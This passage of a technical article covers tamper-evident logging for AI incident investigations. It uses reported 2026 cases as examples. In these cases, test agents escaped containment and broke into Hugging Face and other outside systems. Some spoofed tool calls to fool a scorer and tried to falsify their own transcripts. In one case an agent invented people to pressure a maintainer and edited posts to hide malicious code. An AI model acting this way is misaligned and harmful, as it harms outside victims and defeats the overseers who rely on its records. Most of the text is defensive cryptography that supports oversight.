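# Tamper-evident and privacy-preserving logging for AI incident forensics

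## What investigators need to know, and the basic cryptographic tools

Tamper-evident logging means keeping records so that anyone who checks them can detect later changes. Privacy-preserving logging lets the checker confirm something about the records without reading all of them. Both ideas come from cryptography and auditing and are older than modern AI. They matter for AI incidents because the party with the best evidence, usually the model's developer or the company that ran the computers, is often also under suspicion.

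A victim's own logs seldom make up for this. They show what was done to the victim's machines, but rarely which model did it or who ran that model. When AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a host of AI models and datasets, in July 2026, the company recorded more than 17,000 attacker events and used them to rebuild the timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, still listed the model behind the attack as unknown. The identification came from OpenAI, which noticed suspicious activity in its own research systems on July 19, connected it to the break-in a day later and disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

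### Five questions for the record keeper

Below, "record keeper" means the AI developer or compute provider whose log is being examined. "Investigator" means the outside party who must decide whether to believe that log: a regulator, a court, an evaluator, a victim or a foreign government. The investigator has five questions.

1. Which model acted?
2. What did it do?
3. On what instructions?
4. What code did the machines run?
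5. Is anything missing?

Real investigations start from a similar list. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July intrusion on OpenAI's premises. They agreed with the company to ask which models took part, what prompts the models had, what the models did and in what order, and whether they tried to conceal it.

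Investigators need more than a product name to identify which model acted. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for the exact version of the model and of the system around it. They also ask for settings such as the random seed, which an investigator would need to reconstruct the run.

The main evidence of a model's actions is the transcript, which records the inputs, outputs and tool calls of one model run and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues also want logs from the harness, the code that passes messages between the model and its tools, because the fault may be there. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's memory, its permissions and its messages to other agents.

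It is harder than it looks to establish what an agent was instructed to do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that lets an agent email documents and states that a person approves every external email. For one email to a press address, the agent's interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions held no approval for that email. The confirmation shows that the interface recorded an event, but it is weak evidence of what the employee meant to allow.

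Investigators need to know what code ran, which a transcript can't fully establish. A data center operator may deny having trained a certain model, or a developer may state that a safety filter was running. Evidence about these claims has to come from the machines, for instance through attestation, a statement signed by a key inside a chip.

Missing records can have innocent causes. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. An investigator who arrives after the 30 days cannot tell routine deletion from a cover-up unless there is a separate record of the deletion.

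### Who might falsify the record

An outside intruder starts with the access of whatever account they have stolen. An intruder who has administrator rights on a machine can edit or delete the logs stored there, but can't alter copies the machine has already sent to another system without breaking into that system too.

An employee who runs the logging system can switch it off for one job, drop rows from a database or misuse a signing key, all without breaking in. The main obstacle is division of duties, since colleagues hold other copies and other keys.

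A company's managers can rewrite every copy of a log that the company holds, sign the new version with genuine keys, show different versions to different investigators, or run a job on machines that log nothing. They cannot change records that outsiders already have, such as the victim's logs, a network operator's traffic records, or a log fingerprint that the company handed over earlier. Much of tamper-evident logging consists of getting such fingerprints to outsiders early, without revealing the log's contents.

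A government can order a company to falsify its records and forbid it to tell anyone. It can also pressure several firms at once, including firms that are supposed to check each other, so two nominally independent parties in the same jurisdiction may offer little protection against that government.

The model itself also belongs on the list. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, apparently to fool an automated scorer. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had spoofed tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the spoofing they saw was small in scale and easy to spot, though they could not rule out subtler cases. How much a model can tamper with depends on how well it is contained. These agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the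 system that executes tool calls, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one managed to edit its transcript afterward.

The stakes are higher when states suspect one another. Suppose country A traces an attack on its power grid to a data center in country B, and B denies any part in it. B would issue the same denial whether or not one of its laboratories was responsible, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the denial should barely change A's suspicion. The denial could also be sincere but wrong. Before July 19, for example, OpenAI might in good faith have denied that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A should change its mind only on evidence that a guilty B would have had trouble producing.

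B also has reason for doubt, since A could have forged the logs behind the accusation. Opening the data center's records might clear B, but they also hold customers' data and perhaps state secrets. A way to check the records without reading them in bulk would help both sides, provided B had set it up before the accusation.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and timestamps

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash. Trying inputs at random would take around 2^128 attempts.

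Suppose a company gives an investigator the hash of a transcript in July and the transcript itself in September. If the investigator hashes the transcript and gets the same value, it is identical to the one hashed in July. The investigator has to keep the July hash out of the company's reach, because anyone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match. A Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) lets the investigator check millions of records against a single top hash.

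A bare hash can leak what it is supposed to hide. Say a developer wants to fix its answer to "which model ran this job?" without revealing the answer yet, and it has 40 models. If it publishes the hash of the model's name, anyone who knows the 40 names can hash each of them and see which one fits. The remedy is a salt, a long random value that goes into the hash together with the message:

c = H(salt, message)

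Here H is the hash function and c is the commitment. The developer picks a fresh salt, computes c and publishes it. Later it reveals the salt and the message, and the investigator recomputes c. The scheme has two properties:

- **Hiding:** someone who sees only c learns nothing useful about the message. With a 256-bit salt, testing the 40 names would mean trying each of them with 2^256 possible salts.
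- **Binding:** the developer cannot later open c to a different message. To do so it would need a second salt and message with the same hash, which is exactly the kind of pair that nobody can feasibly find.

For the commitment to be binding, the input to H must also mark where the salt ends and the message begins. Otherwise, the same string could be read as two different salt-message pairs. A record keeper can also refuse to open a commitment. If it destroys the salt, the investigator can prove that it committed to something but has no way to learn what it was.

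A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. Signing combines the private key with the hash of the data, and anyone can check the result with the public key. In Zhao's example, the firm's mail gateway could sign each delivery record, which gives the recipient, the attachment and the time (here 10:02:15). If someone later changes the recipient, the check fails. But a signature identifies a key, and whoever controls the key can use it again. A company that deletes ten entries from its own log can sign the shorter version, and the new signature will be valid.

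Signatures can also become insecure over time. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and that there is no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Most signatures now in use rely on one of these two.

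If the weaknesses extend to signatures, someone who can exploit them could forge an old log entry that passes every check, and an honest signer could no longer prove that it had not signed the entry. An investigator would then have a particular reason to want post-quantum signatures from these two companies, because they know the weaknesses and are also likely record keepers. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Older logs also need a new post-quantum signature and timestamp from an outside party before forgery becomes practical.

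To get a trusted timestamp, the record keeper sends a hash of the data to an outside authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the data itself. If a developer obtains a timestamp for a transcript at 09:00 on July 14, the transcript existed in that form by then, and the developer cannot backdate a different version without the authority's help. The timestamp doesn't show when the transcript was created. If the run ended on July 1, the developer had 13 days to edit the transcript before timestamping it, so the length of the delay also matters.

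A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the usual example, a color-blind checker has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her. The prover wants to show her that the colors differ without telling her which ball is red. She puts the balls behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. He then says whether she swapped them. If the colors were the same, he would have to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 right answers, she is convinced that the colors differ but still does not know which ball is red. For a log, the hidden data would be the records behind a commitment, and the statement might be that none of them shows a connection to the victim's servers. The proof would cover only the records in the log,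 so it would still succeed if the record keeper had left such a connection out.

### Integrity, authenticity, completeness and truth

Whether investigators can trust a log depends on four separate properties. Integrity means nobody has changed the log since some fixed moment. Authenticity means it comes from the party it names as its source. A log is complete if it holds everything it should, and true if its entries match what happened. Hashes, commitments and timestamps protect integrity, and signatures add authenticity, but none of these tools can establish completeness or truth.

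People easily confuse these properties. Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make about their agents. In the email example, the agent's log for March carries valid signatures, and each entry includes the hash of the one before. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have been using the account, and the signatures can't be used to determine which.

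Zhao proves that a log alone cannot show that an agent complied if the agent can leave actions out of it. In one possible history, the agent sent emails a and b, both with approval. In another, it also sent c without approval and left c out of its log. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "The agent complied" would be wrong in the second history, so the only safe verdict is that the log is inconclusive. Proving a violation is easier, because one authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that does not cover it are enough.

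The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. This is reasonable for a company protecting itself, but less so for an intruder or an employee who wants to frame someone. Without this assumption, investigators can establish even less from a log. Some designs accept that logs may omit actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

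A hash chain can't detect a log entry that was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a coding harness's own record and then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This result was inevitable because the harness hashes whatever it writes, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a discovery.

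Their observation of an unmodified harness, SWE-agent, is more worrying. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, even though no one was trying to deceive anybody. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

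Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and mixed the altered records with the originals. They tested three AI models. One flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones, and the other two flagged 49% of the altered records. Human readers caught 37% by majority vote of three. A false entry that is consistent with the rest of the record is hard to notice, and exposing it usually requires a second account of the same events from someone other than the record keeper.

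## What the 2026 AI hacking investigations could verify

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked real systems outside the test. Each organization held most of the evidence about its own case. Their investigations are therefore a good guide to what can be verified from ordinary logs and what outsiders still have to take on the record keeper's word.

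### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records

The attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it let them install software through Artifactory, a package server it hosted. The agents found ways to reach the internet through that server and used part of it as a message board. Wijk and colleagues, who examined the case for the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

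Hugging Face could see what the attacker did but could not identify it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Fortune (2026) noted that most of them failed. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, so its timeline depended on records left by the attacker. In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face considered whether the attacker's model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an openly downloadable one with no safeguards. The model mainly responsible turned out to be a research model that OpenAI had never released.

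OpenAI had relevant records well before then. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff decided the run could continue. On July 5, after heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out, responders found signs that someone had taken it over with administrator rights and took the server offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. A tamper-evident log would not have helped here, because the records existed and staff had read them without seeing what they meant.

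Outsiders have difficulty establishing even what happened to the evidence at that point. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, summarized a talk by OpenAI and listed the deletion of the agents' messages among the company's responses to the outage. According to OpenAI's report, responders preserved the server's storage. Both can be true if responders copied the storage before deleting the messages, but only OpenAI knows what the copy contains.

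OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations within four days. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity in its own systems, but nothing yet tied that activity to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an account on an outside storage platform, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It said it had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account in its investigation.

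This match is much better evidence than either company's word. The companies had collected their records separately, and Hugging Face's public disclosure had not named any credential, server or account that OpenAI could have copied. Two investigations would almost never find the same credential by chance, because credentials are long random strings. As a hypothetical example, suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the attack came from OpenAI's systems, and judges the three matches 10,000 times likelier if it did than if it didn't. The odds rise to 100 to 1. To fake the match, one company would have had to know what the other held, or both would have had to collude, and OpenAI had a strong incentive not to produce a match.

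Of the matching items, the credentials are weaker evidence than the server name, because two unrelated attackers could easily pick up the same leaked credential. An agent had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and a credential for the outside storage account had leaked too. An unrelated attacker would have little reason to leave traces of OpenAI's package server at Hugging Face, but an intruder who had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there could have left them. Ruling that out required the transcripts, which only OpenAI had.

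In September, outside researchers found a third set of records, which neither company had kept. The agents had stored pieces of their code in almost a million links on a public link-shortening service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, describes how the researchers followed these links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it confirmed that the code matched what it had found. Since neither company ran the service, the match should count as evidence even to someone who distrusts both. Finding the links took luck, because three of the researchers happened to work at a startup whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June, and they began looking for other traces only when they learned of this on September 11.

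### Six days inside OpenAI

Most of what anyone could learn about the agents' instructions and reasoning was in OpenAI's files. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits to run its models.

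Most of that money was spent on reading transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team handed most of the analysis to assistant agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice was awkward because about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The assistants made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large part of the data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues saw no outright lies from the assistants but were not confident they would have noticed any. They also point out that nobody could have done the analysis by hand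 in the time available.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation's terms. It set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and added one of the seven questions. The agreement did not cover the agents' first message boards in May, their later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, any attacks on unrelated targets, the training that had produced the behavior, or the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation. The team did not see OpenAI's report before both reports were published on August 26.

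OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. The team could open its report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful because investigators who could not honestly make it would have to omit or change it, and readers would know that something was missing.

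Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for telling readers. But investigators who need the goodwill of the developer they are investigating to get access are in a weak position, however good the logs are. The section "Legal duties and technical standards for AI logs" covers whether the law should guarantee access.

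Within these terms, the team learned that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, though a few might have used something else. The agents were originally instructed to complete ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw. Once on the message board, they also took assignments from one another. The team could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so it could not test whether that model would produce transcripts like these. The identification therefore depends on OpenAI's labels.

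### How complete and reliable the data were

At first, the team had far less evidence than it needed. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

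For the last visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to an agent in the set. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity between July 7 and July 13. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. Some activity was missing because an agent's container (its isolated workspace) had reset and wiped its recent history, and some because transcripts stopped too early.

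This test was clever because it used one record to measure the gaps in another. It would still miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI also supplied both records, so the test would not detect any agents the company had removed from both. The section "Detecting activity that was never logged" covers this problem.

The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, without the timestamps for individual actions that an investigator needs to match them to a victim's log. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. The team instead found moments when an agent saw a clock time, for instance in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. When it tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI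 did retrieve the exact times of 20 actions as a check, so its systems held at least some of the missing information.

The copy of the message board dates from July 20. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory around July 13 and to the cluster of machines it ran on by July 19, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages before the copy was made. The team thought it unlikely that they had, because the agents it studied had little reason to do so and had failed whenever they tried. This reasoning is fair for the period up to July 13, but the team had no transcripts from the following week, when the agents' access was greatest.

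Investigators had only OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, but this is weak reassurance because human readers in the *Hearsay* experiments caught few of the altered records. Some of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by the agents themselves.

None of this suggests that OpenAI doctored its evidence. Its records agree with other records where outsiders can compare them. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruder on July 13, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. But checks like this cover only the moments when an agent interacted with someone else's system, and much of what the investigators wanted to know happened inside OpenAI.

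### Cases that the victims had not noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three organizations. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but these organizations apparently did not. The two that Anthropic reached before publishing had detected nothing. The break-ins might never have been discovered without Anthropic's own transcripts.

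The review also missed an incident. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun, and identified a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The sources it lists are internal and include its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents). The transcripts were not a sample of customers' conversations. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but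 no others of similar severity.

Finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the search would catch others. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. Planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts would have given a better estimate of how many it misses. AI reviewers can also be misled by a model's false account of its own situation. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. The reviewer in the large search did catch that incident.

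In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. By then it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So even a complete and genuine transcript may not show why a model acted. Experiments like these require the model as well as its records, and the METR and Redwood team at OpenAI had only the records.

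METR got broader terms from Anthropic. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also let employees share confidential information.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. An agent may therefore be able to change its own accounts' posts even on an outside platform.

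The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The team noticed this through general security monitoring, and nobody had been watching the evaluation itself. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone on for longer. The first clue came from network traffic, and AISI then used the transcripts, a separate source, to work out what had happened. It later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and planned an independent review by METR.

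In response, AISI is adding systems that monitor evaluations as they run, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its monitoring to most internal use of agents. This should help both organizations notice problems earlier, but outsiders who doubt their records still need a way to check them.

### Gaps in the evidence and techniques that address them

| Gap in the 2026 investigations | Technique that would address it |
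|---|---|
| OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained administrator access | An append-only log whose current fingerprint regularly goes to outside parties, so that later changes show |
| Investigators had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted | A commitment to each transcript as soon as the run ends, which investigators can compare with the file they receive |
| Individual actions had no timestamps | Trusted timestamps on the hashes of small batches of actions |
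| Just under 10% of message-board activity was missing, and Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts | Comparison with records from separate systems, such as a network tap, a device on a cable that copies or hashes the traffic |
| Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | A second record made where the agents cannot reach it, and attestation of the software that writes the log |
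| Outsiders could not confirm which model had produced the transcripts | A commitment to the model's weights (its learned parameters), and recomputation, which means running part of the record again on a trusted machine |
| Victims that had noticed nothing depended on Anthropic's account | Selective disclosure, in which the developer shows a victim the records that concern it and proves that they belong to the committed log |
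| OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact the findings | Selective disclosure can show that the visible parts are genuine and how much is hidden, but access itself has to come from a contract or the law |

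## Hash chains and Merkle trees that reveal later changes

OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, and the METR and Redwood team could not check whether the copy matched the board as it stood before agents gained administrator access. Sending an outside party a 32-byte hash of everything written to the board so far, every hour, would have made this check possible. Hash chains and Merkle trees are two ways to compute such a hash.

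### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, such as a string of zeros. With eight records, h_1 depends only on record 1, h_2 depends on records 1 and 2, and h_8 depends on all eight.

Suppose the record keeper gives h_8 to an investigator and later changes record 3. This changes h_3, which changes h_4, and so on up to h_8. When the investigator recomputes the chain from the eight records, the result does not match the h_8 received earlier. Deleting, inserting or swapping records has the same effect. If the investigator had also kept h_2 and h_5, h_2 would still match but h_5 would not, so the first change must be in records 3 to 5.

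The prototype *Agent Flight Recorder* stores in each log entry the hash of the previous one, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. In a test with edits at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, this chain revealed nine. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry held its hash. Checking the chain doesn't require an outside copy, but a forger who recomputes every hash after the edit leaves no trace in the log. To detect that, an outsider needs to hold the newest hash.

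### Protecting entries written before a break-in

An intruder who takes over a logging machine also gets its keys. If a single key authenticates the whole log, the intruder can rewrite all of it undetected. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called the property that prevents this "forward integrity". It means that someone who breaks in at time t cannot alter what the machine logged before t without detection.

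Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap method with this property. They had set out the steps in an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*:

1. Before logging starts, the machine shares a random secret key, A_0, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry j, the logging machine extends a hash chain and uses the current key, A_j, to compute a tag on the newest hash. Nobody can compute a valid tag without the key.
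3. It derives the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and permanently erases A_j.

An intruder who breaks in just after entry 500 finds only the key A_501. Computing A_500 from it would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible, so the intruder cannot forge a tag for any of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute every key and check every tag. The intruder can delete entries, but a properly closed log ends with a tagged closing entry. To close the log after cutting it back to entry 400, the intruder would need A_401, which the logging machine no longer has.

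The method can't protect anything logged after the break-in, and it fails if an old key survives in a backup. It also assumes that the logging machine was trustworthy at first. A company that plans to falsify its own log can keep A_0. Forward integrity is therefore useful against intruders and escaped agents, but not against the record keeper. If OpenAI had used it on the server in the July incident, it could have protected entries logged before the agents took over.

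Schneier and Kelsey point out that none of this is necessary if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because the first machine can send each entry there immediately. Data centers usually have such connections, so a developer would probably do better to copy each entry to a separate, well-protected machine as it is written, and rely on changing keys only where the connection may fail.

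### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Checking a single record against a hash chain takes a lot of data. To show that record 3 belongs to the chain ending in h_8, the keeper has to supply h_2 and records 3 to 8. With millions of records, that is slow, and it may expose other customers' data.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. For eight records, it looks like this:

```
                    root
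              /              \
         N1-4                  N5-8
        /    \                /    \
    N1-2      N3-4        N5-6      N7-8
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   L1  L2    L3  L4      L5  L6    L7  L8
```

L1 is the hash of record 1, N1-2 is the hash of L1 and L2 together, and N1-4 is the hash of N1-2 and N3-4. The root depends on all eight records.

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the keeper supplies the record and three hashes: L4, N1-2 and N5-8. The investigator, who already has the root, then computes:

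1. L3 = H(record 3)
2. N3-4 = H(L3, L4)
3. N1-4 = H(N1-2, N3-4)
4. root = H(N1-4, N5-8)

If the result matches the root, record 3 was in the tree when the keeper computed the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it works without showing the investigator any of the other records.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives exact rules for such trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers. The rules put a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing. Without the different prefixes, a dishonest keeper could present the pair L3 and L4 as a record, because the pair's hash is already in the tree.

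### Consistency proofs between an old root and a new one

Investigators also need to know that the log has only grown since they last saw it. Suppose an investigator received a root when the log held six records and another when it held eight. The keeper can prove that the first six are unchanged with another three hashes: N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. The investigator checks two equations:

- old root = H(N1-4, N5-6)
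- new root = H(N1-4, H(N5-6, N7-8))

N1-4 and N5-6 together fix the first six records, and both equations use them. If the keeper had changed record 3 in between, the new tree would contain a different N1-4. No single value of N1-4 would satisfy both equations, so the keeper could not produce a valid proof.

Crosby and Wallach introduced this use of Merkle trees in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Earlier systems assumed a trusted author who signed the data, but Crosby and Wallach wanted to check an author nobody trusted. They stress that such a log is tamper-evident only if somebody asks for the proofs. If investigators skip a root, the keeper can change the records added since the last root they checked, undetected. The proofs are so small that investigators have little reason to skip any.

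Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A billion records is just under 2^30, so a proof takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. The formula in *RFC 9162* gives a maximum of 31 hashes for a consistency proof in a log of that size. An inclusion proof for any one of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would need at most 29 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million entries from ordinary server logs. A proof for a randomly chosen entry took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain.

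### Proving that a search or deletion was honest

Crosby and Wallach also let each node of the tree store a summary of the records below it. For example, a node can be flagged if any record below it is flagged. The hashes cover the flags, so changing a flag changes the root. When an investigator asks for every flagged record, the keeper returns them with the hashes of the branches it left out, and the investigator checks that none of those branches is flagged.

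Anthropic's search picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. If its systems had flagged such transcripts in a Merkle tree as they were written, Anthropic could have proved to METR that its list included every flagged transcript, but not that the flagging software had recognized every case of internet access.

The same method makes routine deletion easier to check. The keeper deletes unflagged records, leaves a hash in place of each deleted branch, and can show that the branch contained nothing it was supposed to keep. In a test on four million log entries, Crosby and Wallach kept only the 1.9% that came from one server and could discard 95% of the tree. A developer could delete most transcripts after 30 days and still prove that it had kept everything flagged as part of an incident. Investigators would have to check the older roots before the deletion, because the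 keeper can't produce some consistency proofs once the records are gone.

### What one entry in an agent's log should hold

A log can pass every one of these checks and still be useless if its entries leave out what investigators need. For a model that uses tools, one entry should hold at least the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Position and time | A sequence number and the exact time of the action |
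| Model | A hash of the model's weights and the version of the software around it |
| Input | Everything the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents |
| Output | The model's reply, with any written reasoning |
| Requested tool call | The tool and arguments the model asked for |
| Executed tool call | The command the machine ran |
| Result | What the tool returned or changed |
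| Permission | The automatic checks applied and any human approval |

Logs need separate fields for requested and executed tool calls because the two can differ, as they did when agents spoofed tool calls in the July incident. *Agent Flight Recorder* separates them and also records which agent delegated a task to which. The delegation records would have been useful on a message board where agents gave each other assignments.

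*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may be private, and some providers' contracts forbid logging it. This seems a mistake for a developer investigating its own models, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning, and the log can hold a salted hash of it without revealing the text. The design also has no field for the model's weights, perhaps because a company that rents a model from another firm cannot see them. A developer can hash the weights once, when a server loads them, and repeat the hash in every entry. This records only which model the log's keeper claims to have run, and hardware attestation can provide stronger evidence.

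Inputs and outputs can be very long, so the entry usually holds their hashes while the content is kept in separate encrypted storage. The format has to be exact, because two programs that write the same data with the fields in a different order will produce different hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore uses an encoding that allows only one way to write each entry.

Even the length of an entry can reveal something about its contents. In a hospital, for example, an unusually long entry may contain a scan. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) makes every entry the same size by replacing each field with a hash, and suggests 8 to 12 fields. The basic construction does not add a salt, so anyone who adopts it should add one to protect fields with few possible values, such as the model's name. The section "Disclosing one record without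 exposing the rest" explains how separate hashes let a keeper reveal a single field.

### Keeping the logger out of the agent's reach

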